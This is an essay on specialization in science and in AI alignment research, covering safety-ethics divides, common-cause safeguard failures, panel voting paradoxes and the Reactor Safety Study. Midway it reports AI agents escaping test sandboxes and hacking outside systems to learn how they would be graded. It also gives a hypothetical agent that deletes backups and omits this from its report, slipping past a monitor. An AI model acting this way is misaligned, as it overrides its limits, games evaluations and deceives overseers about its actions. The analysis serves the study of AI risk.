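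So new knowledge can narrow people and enlarge teams, but the effect here was modest. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 24% of the growth of teams in the Soviet-strong subfields (8 percentage points out of 33), which they caution is a rough calculation. Teams grew by 23% even in subfields with little Soviet work to absorb. Many theorems arriving at once may also be harder to absorb than the same number arriving over thirty years. These tests are consistent with Jones's premise, but in a weaker form than "the death of the Renaissance man" suggests.

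### What it costs to move between fields

A narrow start would matter less if researchers could change fields easily. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared the journals cited by each of 25.8 million papers with those its authors had cited in their recent work, and counted less overlap as a larger move. Among papers with the smallest moves, 7.4% ranked in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of papers with the largest moves.

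Much of this gap arises because researchers who make large moves differ from those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the penalty was much smaller, though it did not disappear. The penalty appears across fields, career stages and funding arrangements, and it has grown over the past five decades, as one would expect if each field now takes longer to learn.

Researchers may also change subject because their old line of work has stopped producing results, in which case their later papers might have done badly anyway. The COVID-19 pandemic offered a partial test, because it gave many scientists a reason to change subject unrelated to how their own research was going. Hill and colleagues found a substantial penalty for these changes too.

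*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) summarises an outside evaluation of an earlier draft. The evaluator praised the data but thought the draft underexplored the benefits of moving, and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the result. The timing point is a good one, since work that crosses fields often takes longer to win recognition. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals as a proxy for fields. A researcher who takes a familiar method to a new audience will cite new journals without having moved far.

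Part of the disadvantage of changing fields comes from how other people treat outsiders. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes who changed direction by an average amount were 5.3% less likely to get in, a drop of 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%. Most applicants at that stage have few publications for anyone to cite. The penalty looked smaller for those with a recommender in the new field, but that difference was not statistically clear on the main measure. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* found a less consistent pattern among journal reviewers. Their assessments varied only modestly with a paper's breadth, and the direction depended on whether the breadth was in its topic or in the knowledge it drew on. Journals that called themselves interdisciplinary rated both kinds of breadth more highly, so editors can control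 at least part of the penalty.

Depth in the subject at hand does seem to help. Among 959 researchers with complete data, Nee and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in depth went with an 8.2% increase in one plus a citation score adjusted for field and year. The same increase in breadth went with a gain of 1.8%, which is indistinguishable from zero, and having both brought no clear extra benefit. In their fitted model, narrow but deep researchers scored 0.62, broad but shallow ones 0.48, and those who were both broad and deep 0.67, so breadth did not lower the scores of researchers who also had depth.

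Whether specialists or generalists do better also depends on what is happening in their field. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, returned to the Soviet case and compared mathematicians who had published in a single subfield during the 1980s with those whose work was most spread out. They measured output by counting papers, weighted by citations. In subfields with little Soviet influence, specialists' output fell by 22% relative to generalists'. In the most affected subfields, their estimates imply that specialists gained about 43% on generalists, mostly because generalists did worse. Generalists' output fell by 37% compared with generalists in less affected subfields, while specialists' output rose by 16% compared with specialists in those subfields. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that specialists could absorb the new results faster, and show that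 specialists also became more popular as collaborators.

In that study, someone who split their papers evenly between two branches of pure mathematics could count as a generalist. Everyone in the sample was a specialist compared with the range of subjects a release decision involves, which includes security, economics and philosophy.

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at leading machine learning venues in the decade before 2012. That year, the neural network AlexNet made a breakthrough in image recognition and set off the rise of deep learning, which uses many-layered networks. Scientists who stuck closely to their earlier research published more, but after 2012 their work had less impact. Those who were already successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly.

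Rapid change in a field can help specialists or hurt them. Soviet theorems on integral equations added to what specialists in that subject already knew, while deep learning made much of the older expertise in statistical methods less useful. A new method of training AI models could do either to alignment researchers, and they may not find out which until they have worked with the old one for several years.

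### What citations miss about judgment

Most of these studies measure success by citations, which are a poor measure of a researcher's judgment because researchers cite papers for many reasons. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* reports that scholars accused of sexual misconduct lost citations, while those accused of scientific misconduct had no detectable loss, even though only the second kind of accusation bears on the quality of their research.

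Overall risk judgments are also rarely published as research papers. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, would not appear in a citation database. A machine learning researcher who has read deeply in security and economics but published on neither would count as narrow in all of these studies.

Counting hits also rewards a different kind of performance from the kind that release decisions require. A researcher who writes one famous paper and nine forgettable ones in a decade has done well, but for an official deciding on releases, one disastrous mistake outweighs nine correct decisions.

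The pivot penalty applies to people trying to make discoveries in a field new to them. An integrator instead weighs other people's discoveries, which probably takes less time to learn, but none of these studies measured how well newcomers do it.

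## How alignment research is divided

The burden-of-knowledge theory holds that people specialize most in fields where there is most to learn. If it is right, alignment research should be one of the less specialized fields in science, because it is so young and small that a newcomer should be able to move easily between its branches. That prediction conflicts with the premise that alignment researchers are specializing like researchers in other fields.

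One reply is that many people in this young field are not new to research. A cryptographer who takes up alignment at 35 has already spent a decade learning a subject with a long literature, and an economist or philosopher may have done the same. The burden of knowledge in their earlier fields had already made them specialize. In that case, the divisions within alignment research should follow the borders of the older disciplines and should have existed from the beginning.

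Researchers may also stay in one branch even when they understand the neighbouring ones well. An AI company can hire someone into a team with a fixed task and promote them for results on that task, while researchers outside the companies can study only what the companies let them see. Published evidence on how AI companies divide these jobs is hard to find, but the effect of limited access on outside researchers is easier to trace.

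Each explanation implies a different remedy. A course in economics may help a cryptographer whose knowledge is too narrow, but it won't help a researcher who can't study a model because the company won't share it.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

The best data are on the division between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers, who include most people working on alignment, worry about advanced systems that deceive people or escape human control. Ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and who should be held responsible for them.

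In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) filtered 102,329 papers published by twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained a keyword from a safety or ethics list and that a language model judged to be mainly about one of the two subjects. Only 9.5% of these papers contained keywords from both lists. They also mapped co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

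This is a wide separation. If authors were paired at random, with each camp keeping its current number of links, only about half of the links would fall within a single camp.

The same data contain the best counter-evidence. The network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had mixed records, more than the pure safety authors (27%) and pure ethics authors (22%) combined. It is not clear how the 83.1% figure accounts for them. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stayed within their own camp, which gives 83.1% overall if the network contains only two groups. So the calculation apparently either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to the nearer camp. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two camps, and assigning them to one would hide that they belong to both.

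The 51% figure is a generous estimate, because one ethics keyword in a single paper is enough to classify a safety researcher as "mixed". The keyword lists also nearly overlap in places. For example, "AI transparency" is a safety term and "transparency" is an ethics term.

The method itself also produces some of the separation, because it uses the same papers to assign authors to camps and to link them. For example, two people whose only papers are two safety papers they wrote together both count as safety authors, and the link between them counts as a collaboration within safety. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions that had shuffled labels or rewired links. Both procedures break the connection between an author's papers and label, so the comparisons can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from using the same papers for both purposes.

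According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The detailed results, however, are for authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest chains of coauthors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Most of this concentration comes from the network's general dependence on a few prolific people, rather than from a particular fragility in contact between the camps, because the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains when the safety and ethics labels were randomly shuffled.

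The length of the chains is better evidence of a gap. Five or fewer steps connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were that close, so ethics researchers are also scattered.

The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research first appears. The language model was also instructed to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity, so the results can't show whether alignment researchers work with security specialists. Because the network pools six years of papers, it can't show whether any researcher has become more specialized.

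*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) fills part of the first gap. It covers 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, including preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. A language model read each paper and scored how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The study classified the 95.4% of papers that scored low on both as "disengagement". Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

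Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show that it is deliberate. A paper on why image classifiers fail in fog has no particular reason to discuss racial bias in hiring. Most papers in any two neighbouring fields might look disengaged by this standard, and the study does not compare other pairs of fields. The scoring is also rough. When the two researchers rated 272 of the papers themselves, their initial agreement was only moderate on engagement and lower on integration, and it rose after they looked at the model's reasons for its scores.

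Their more useful finding is that the two fields often use the same words for different problems.

| Shared term | Typical concern in AI ethics | Typical concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Whose values a system should follow | How to train a system to follow given preferences |
| Interpretability | Explaining an automated decision so that people can act on it | Tracing the mechanisms inside a model to monitor or control it |
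| Governance | Holding someone liable for harm | Keeping systems robust and reliable throughout their use |
| Benchmarks | Whether outcomes are fair | Whether a system is robust, open to misuse or dangerously capable |

Suppose two experts tell an official that a model is interpretable. One means that a rejected loan applicant can find out what to change to get approved, and the other means that researchers have traced how the model does arithmetic. These are different claims, each supported by only one expert, but to the official it seems that two experts have independently confirmed the same claim.

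Papers that cross the divide mostly discuss values and governance. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as genuinely bridging the fields dealt with robustness against attack, while about 20% of the disengaged papers did. Robustness may have less to do with ethics, but they cite a proof that making a system learn both robustly and privately is harder than achieving either alone, so some technical questions need both fields. Researchers may be crossing where they have less to learn, which would fit the idea that they arrive with different training. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise this idea when they ask whether some of the tension comes from the disciplines each field draws on rather than from a disagreement about values. They did not study funding or institutions, which could be the larger cause.

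### Behaviour and internals

The technical work is also divided. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, distinguish behavioural approaches, which examine a model's inputs and outputs, from representational approaches, which examine its internal workings.

Behavioural and representational researchers would study GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to report its own actions differently. A behavioural researcher would give the model many tasks and compare its reports with a log of what it did. They might also have people rate its answers so that further training could reward honest ones. A representational researcher would record the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, during honest and dishonest reports. They could then train a simple program, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe worked, they might also try steering, which means adjusting the activations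 as the model runs to push it towards honesty.

Behavioural tests measure what people care about, and they work on any model that one can use. But a model may behave differently outside the test, and some flaws do not affect test scores. For example, Reis and La Cava mention language models that were trained on web data corrupted with medical misinformation and did as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on clean data.

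Looking inside a model might be informative, but internal evidence is hard to interpret. A single artificial neuron can help represent several unrelated concepts, the number of possible activation patterns is enormous, and researchers mostly find concepts they already thought to look for. A probe can also detect the wrong property. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a warning that a probe meant to detect truthfulness might instead detect whether a sentence contains a negation. Researchers have to check the model's inputs and outputs to find out which property the probe detects.

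Each approach is useful for checking the other, and a researcher who knows only one will struggle to judge how much a result from the other is worth. Reis and La Cava call the field deeply split, but they rely on remarks in earlier surveys about incompatible terminology and limited communication. One of those surveys describes insular groups even among people who test behaviour. These remarks don't show how many researchers do both kinds of work, or how long it takes to learn the second.

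Access to model weights helps explain why some researchers study activations and others study behaviour. Many developers keep the weights of their most advanced models secret, so outside researchers cannot inspect the activations and have to study behaviour. The arrival of specialists from other fields explains the division less well, because both approaches draw heavily on machine learning. If access is the main cause, researchers inside the companies should be less divided than those outside, and publishing weights should reduce the division.

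Reis and La Cava recommend releasing more model weights openly. A security specialist, who may have spent years trying to keep those weights from being stolen, would point out that anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards.

### Alignment and cybersecurity

Alignment researchers and cybersecurity specialists clash over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe, as Booth (2026) reported for TIME in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*. The dispute intensified after a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers.

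In the best-known case, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test that should have kept them off the internet. They got online anyway and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the test would grade them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe two reactions. The AI safety community largely saw a crisis for alignment that would worsen as agents became more capable and learned to hide their reasoning. Most security practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

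Both accounts of the breach can be true, because either better isolation or agents with no tendency to cheat would have prevented it. Anthropic's emphasis shifted between these two kinds of explanation when it described its own incidents. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that in July the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet, and described them as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on alignment. It said that the faulty test setups had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to break in.

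These two accounts lead to disagreement over who may call a system safe. A security specialist can reasonably call a system safe for a particular use if it cannot reach anything it shouldn't, whatever it might do given the chance. An alignment researcher may reply that this safety lasts only until a more capable model finds a gap. A system can pass one expert's test and fail the other's, so a company that wants to release a model could choose whichever expert is easier to satisfy.

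The people involved do not all fit neatly into the two camps. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents" and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. He also admitted that alignment looks much harder to work on, and declined to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, worried about what 10,000 coordinated agents could do to defences designed against human attackers. Both companies and Anthropic signed an open letter on shared cyberdefence that OpenAI released in August. A public row after a dramatic failure probably makes the fields look further apart than they are in daily work.

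Their priorities differed before these incidents. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Frontier*, when a 2023 open letter called for a pause in "giant AI experiments", many people in cybersecurity were more concerned with protecting AI companies and their models and with the use of AI in attack and defence. The term "AI security" can itself mean protecting an AI system from attackers, using AI to attack or defend other systems, or preventing the theft of a company's model weights.

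The choice of speakers at policy briefings also matters. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complains that specialists in cybersecurity, digital forensics and incident response were absent when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others briefed US senators on the dangers of AI in September 2026. The senators may have heard that AI might kill everyone without hearing from anyone who investigates security breaches.

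Kapoor and Narayanan present their view as a middle ground, though it leans towards the security side. They treat the incidents mainly as a security problem and think extra money would do more good spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. But they reject the idea that decades-old security methods are enough, and they concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their essay shows that people can work across this divide.

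The explanation based on specialists who came from other fields works best here. Cybersecurity has decades of its own literature and habits of investigation, and its practitioners kept those habits when they began working on AI agents. Their employers' incentives may have had the same effect, since security companies sell security products. But the two groups differ in what they see as the cause and what they would fix first, as one would expect from people with different training.

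### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Even people who share a background and read the same forums disagree about where alignment research ends. In a 2026 online argument among AI safety researchers, two of them claimed that almost nobody in the field was working on alignment. They defined alignment as making sure that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would share human values or follow human instructions. They argued that most of the field did less direct work, such as measuring what models can do, assessing risks, designing controls, and advising on policy. They didn't call this a mistake, and noted that neither of them worked on alignment. They later conceded that their original title had been needlessly provocative.

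One critic answered that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, fewer than outsiders might think but far from nobody. That count included incremental research, such as finding better ways to supervise models and studying how honesty learned in training carries over to new situations. The critic argued that much of this research would probably stay useful as models improved, and that calling it something other than alignment stretched the definition. But the critic also thought the field undervalued methods that could work at any level of capability, so they didn't claim that incremental work was enough.

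Others defined alignment research differently. One participant doubted that adding instructions to a current model's prompt had much bearing on superintelligence. Another proposed calling research that only helps later alignment work "meta-alignment". The argument over the word "alignment" reflects a disagreement about whether methods developed on today's models will keep working on much stronger ones. Incremental progress counts for much more in Lau and Irving's Basinland than in their Adversaria. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so more reading would not settle which picture is right.

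Whether alignment research is specialized depends on how it is defined. If it includes only direct work on superintelligence, the field is small enough that one person might know most of it. If it also includes work on today's models, it ranges from the mathematics of neural networks to the investigation of break-ins, and few people can have mastered all of that. Decisions about whether to release a model draw on this broader field. Someone who knew every proposal for aligning a superintelligence could still be unable to tell whether a company's monitoring would catch an agent that had left its test environment.

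The evidence that alignment research is divided is fairly good, but evidence that individual researchers are narrowing is missing. Nobody has followed them through their careers as Agrawal and colleagues followed mathematicians. A study could compare people who entered the field in 2018 with people who entered in 2026, at the same stage of their careers. If the later group covered fewer branches even when both groups came from similar disciplines, the growth of alignment's own literature might be narrowing them. If both groups started in the branch closest to their old discipline and then moved into others, they brought the narrowness from that discipline, and some of it may fade.

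## Whether specialist findings add up to an overall risk judgment

Divisions between specialists would matter much less if someone could calculate the overall risk by putting a number from each expert into a formula. Jones's model of teams that form without effort assumes something like this, while the case for integrators depends on its being false.

Combining specialist findings into an overall risk judgment can go wrong because safeguards can fail together, parts that work well separately can be dangerous in combination, and a panel's verdicts can contradict each other. But engineers have tried this on a large scale for nuclear reactors, and part of the method worked.

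### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a company relies on three safeguards to stop an AI agent from doing serious damage: training that discourages it from overstepping, a monitor that watches its actions, and a sealed-off computing environment. Any one of them is enough to prevent the damage, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

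0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a shared cause accounts for 5 of those 10 percentage points. It is present 5% of the time, and whenever it is present, all three safeguards fail. In the other 95% of cases they fail independently, each about 5.26% of the time, which brings the total for each one back to 10% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.10). The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501

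or about 5%, which is 50 times higher. This is a common-cause failure: one event or false assumption defeats several safeguards at once. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 5%. Removing the shared cause would cut it to about 0.015%.

The three specialists responsible for the safeguards would each report a 10% failure rate in both cases. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, the rate at which all three fail together can be anywhere from zero, if they never all fail at once, to 10%, if they always do. The joint rate therefore can't be calculated from the separate reports alone.

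Several failures can share one ordinary cause. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-ring seals off every engine's oil plugs. Treating the three faults as independent would have given a tiny probability that didn't apply, because the same maintenance error caused all of them.

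Specialist findings about an AI model may all rest on the assumption that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which GPT-6 Astra's apparent awareness of simulations put in doubt. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rates for the training, the monitor and the sealed environment could all be too low. Three specialists would then each report a reassuring result, but their agreement would add little evidence of safety because their errors would have the same cause.

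Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions to see which techniques would fail under the same ones. They found the most overlap among three techniques that take few resources to use with current models. In the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The second is a variant that replaces the human raters with an AI model that follows written principles. In the third, weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor provides the training signal for a stronger model.

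Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to five of the same conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- A model generalizes from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

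The overlap is unsurprising, since all three techniques use feedback to adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities. A company that used all three would have less protection than if the techniques did not overlap.

Other techniques, such as AI debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activations, much like the steering described earlier. Dung and Mai found that dangerous generalization was the only condition on their list to which both were clearly vulnerable. But they knew of no highly capable general system that had been trained through debate.

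These judgments are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Their text is inconsistent with their summary table on whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. The comparison gives no probabilities, and two techniques that share five weaknesses may still rarely fail together if the conditions that expose those weaknesses are rare. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which they consider promising additions because they work very differently. The paper gives good reasons not to multiply the techniques' failure rates together, but it doesn't provide enough information to calculate the overall risk.

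Multiplying also assumes that an extra safeguard can do no harm. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. AI safeguards may interfere with each other too. Dung and Mai worry that representation engineering, especially when combined with training, could make a model better at deceiving people. A monitor that had worked well might then miss more of the deception.

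A formula can still account for a shared cause once someone has identified it, by including it as a separate item with its own probability, as the calculation above did. Engineers can also choose safeguards that work in different ways and keep them physically apart. The hard part is finding the shared cause. The person who built the monitor and the person who trained the model may not realise that they relied on the same test data until they compare notes.

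### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can happen without any part failing. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and engineers can often establish this by testing it alone. Safety, however, depends on how the parts affect each other and their surroundings. Dulac and colleagues write that examining a single valve can show whether the valve is reliable, but not whether the plant is safe.

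Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during the descent, the movement generated false signals. The onboard software interpreted them as a sign that the craft had landed, as it was programmed to do, and shut down the engines, causing the spacecraft to crash. The legs and the software had both performed correctly, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact, so more reliable software would not have prevented the crash.

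An AI release could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose one team trains an agent to write short reports because users dislike long ones. Another team builds a monitor that reads the reports and flags every risky action they mention. The agent deletes some old backups to free up space and leaves this out of its report as a minor step. The monitor finds nothing to flag, and the user approves the work. The user has lost the backups even though both teams met their specifications.

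Such accidents do involve a failure, namely a bad specification, and better specifications are an important part of the remedy. A requirement to ignore signals from the legs until the lander was near the ground might have saved it. But somebody would have had to know enough about both the legs and the software to see that the requirement was needed.

Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately reduced the interactions between its parts. They divided the airspace into sectors, tightly controlled how aircraft passed from one sector to the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. This lets people judge much of the work in one sector without studying all the others. The designers had to understand the whole system, but they used that understanding to make later judgments easier.

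### A panel that contradicts itself

Specialists can also give verdicts that don't fit together. Suppose a panel of three must decide whether to release a model, and all three accept the same rule: release it if and only if its capability is below the danger level and its security holds.

| Panel member | Capability is below the danger level | Security holds | Release the model |
|---|---|---|---|
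| Machine learning researcher | No | Yes | No |
| Security specialist | Yes | No | No |
| Economist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The panel accepts each of the two conditions for release by two votes to one, then rejects the release by the same margin. Its decisions are inconsistent, even though each member's votes are consistent.

This problem is called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it extends beyond majority voting. For linked propositions like these, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group verdicts if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, gives all members equal weight, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

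A panel can avoid the problem by relaxing one of these requirements. It would release the model if it voted only on the two conditions and applied the rule, but not if it voted only on the release. It could also let the machine learning researcher decide about capability and the security specialist about security, and the model would then fail on both conditions. This last procedure is attractive here because each objector knows the most about the condition they object to, though specialists may also exaggerate the dangers they study. The company has to choose a procedure, and the votes don't determine which one is best.

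The dilemma does not always arise. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting stays consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on each proposition, everyone who votes yes is on one side and everyone who votes no is on the other. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every vote, so the group's verdicts are as consistent as that person's. Such an ordering might exist if the members differed only in how cautious they were. It is less likely if each specialist worries mainly about their own field, and none exists for the panel in the table.

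Asking for probabilities instead of votes removes most of the problem. Suppose each "yes" in the first two columns stands for 90% confidence and each "no" for 40%. The panel's average confidence is 73% for each condition, and multiplying the two averages gives a 54% chance that both hold. If each member multiplies first, the results are 36%, 36% and 81%, which average 51%. The two methods still disagree, but only by about 3 percentage points, and neither answer would justify releasing a model that could do great harm. The contradiction arose largely because the vote treated 90% confidence as certainty. (The multiplication assumes that the two conditions are independent, which is doubtful, since a model that is more capable than expected is probably also harder to contain.)

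The discursive dilemma is therefore the weakest of these objections to the recipe. It justifies settling the voting procedure in advance and asking experts how confident they are, but neither step requires an integrator.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers began trying to calculate overall risk from its parts in the 1950s. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 proposal by the director of statistics at Hanford, a site in Washington State where General Electric ran reactors that made plutonium for weapons. The director proposed studying each small malfunction or mistake that could contribute to a disaster and then combining the results. Within eight months, General Electric concluded that it could not get realistic numbers this way, partly because its statisticians did not understand reactors and its engineers did not understand statistics.

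In the 1960s, a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the industry, recognised that the estimates were much too optimistic and attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

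The commission tried again in 1972 and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a team of more than 50 people. They used event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and trace what could happen next, and fault trees, which start with a failure and trace back what could have caused it. The team estimated a probability for each step and combined them to get the chance that a reactor core would melt. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. The study estimated that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

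Dividing the problem let Rasmussen's team use expert judgment for individual steps, where it was more likely to be accurate. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so nobody could estimate its probability from experience, but engineers did have experience with pumps and valves. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, note that nobody on the team supplied a personal estimate of the overall probability of a core melt.

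The NRC had set up the Lewis committee in 1977, after criticism of the study in Congress. Its seven members, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, included past critics and defenders of the study. They concluded that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low.

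Common-cause failure was one of the main problems. To estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail, Rasmussen's team started with a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 for one rod. If the rods failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a trillion. If 1% of single failures had a cause that affected all three, it would be about 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures (the square root of their product), which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". Where data were so poor, they preferred an upper and a lower bound to a single number.

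Another weakness of the Reactor Safety Study was that it did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents. In March 1975, before the final version appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Contrary to the rules, builders had not kept the cables of backup systems properly apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves. The only remaining source of extra cooling water was a pump meant for another purpose, which was too small to be relied on for long. Workers repaired the valves in time.

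An appendix to the study did analyse the Browns Ferry fire. It treated the time at which the last four valves failed as random, which implied a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the valves failed because their shared air supply ran out after frequent use. By the appendix's reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next. The statistical formula was standard, but whoever applied it had not considered how the valves worked.

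The study also made errors that overstated the risk, such as giving operators too little credit for their ability to improvise, which had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, argued in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's numbers were probably pessimistic and could not understate the risk by more than a factor of four.

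In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Under the policy statement that Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress as the agency's chairman, staff could still compare the relative importance of different accidents and use the component analyses where the data were good enough. The NRC also supported wider use of the general method.

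Two months later, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island showed why those parts were worth keeping. Previous safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small losses of coolant and human errors contributed more to risk than people had thought. The accident involved both. Decades later, Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis committee, told an NRC audience that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were more or less right. His assessment seems generous given the study's treatment of fire, but it suggests that the work was better than its reputation in 1979.

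The recipe was therefore better at ranking dangers than at measuring their total. An error that affects every estimate equally leaves the ranking unchanged but can make the total badly wrong. A company can use a ranking to decide which safeguard to improve, but it needs some idea of the total to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

The study is weaker evidence that an integrator would have done better. Rasmussen's team had a broad view of the reactor and still underestimated fire. Someone asked to judge the overall risk without fault trees might also have missed the small coolant losses.

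### When dividing the problem is enough

The best general case for dividing a problem comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which imagines two watchmakers whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. One must start over whenever the telephone interrupts him. The other builds stable units of about ten parts and joins these into larger units, so he loses only a little work at each interruption. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the first watchmaker needs thousands of times as long as the second to finish a watch. Simon argues that complex things are more likely to arise if they can be built up from stable parts, so we should expect many of them to have this structure.

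Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. One example is a building whose rooms have thick walls. Over a few minutes, the temperature in one room depends almost entirely on what happens there. Over a day, heat leaks through the walls, but predicting its effect requires only the average temperature of the neighbouring rooms, not the position of every heater. If an AI system were like this, specialists could study its parts separately and exchange a few summary figures.

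Some systems are harder to divide into parts. Understanding Society's *Complex systems* (2011), a blog essay, gives the example of a business lobby group, which can influence both a government's policies and a healthcare company's strategy without being part of either. AI models pose a similar difficulty because the same weights produce an agent's plan, its actions and its report on what it did. Its skill and honesty are therefore not separate components as a pump and a valve are. A developer has more control over the model's surroundings, and can limit which files an agent may open, require a person to approve payments, and record actions in a log that the agent cannot change. If these boundaries hold, they make it easier for specialists to judge the parts separately.

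Conservative bounds can deal with some of the remaining dependence. Suppose specialists conclude that misuse, theft of the weights, and loss of control each have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The yearly chance of at least one such catastrophe is then at most the sum of these bounds, 3 in 10,000, however closely the three dangers are connected.

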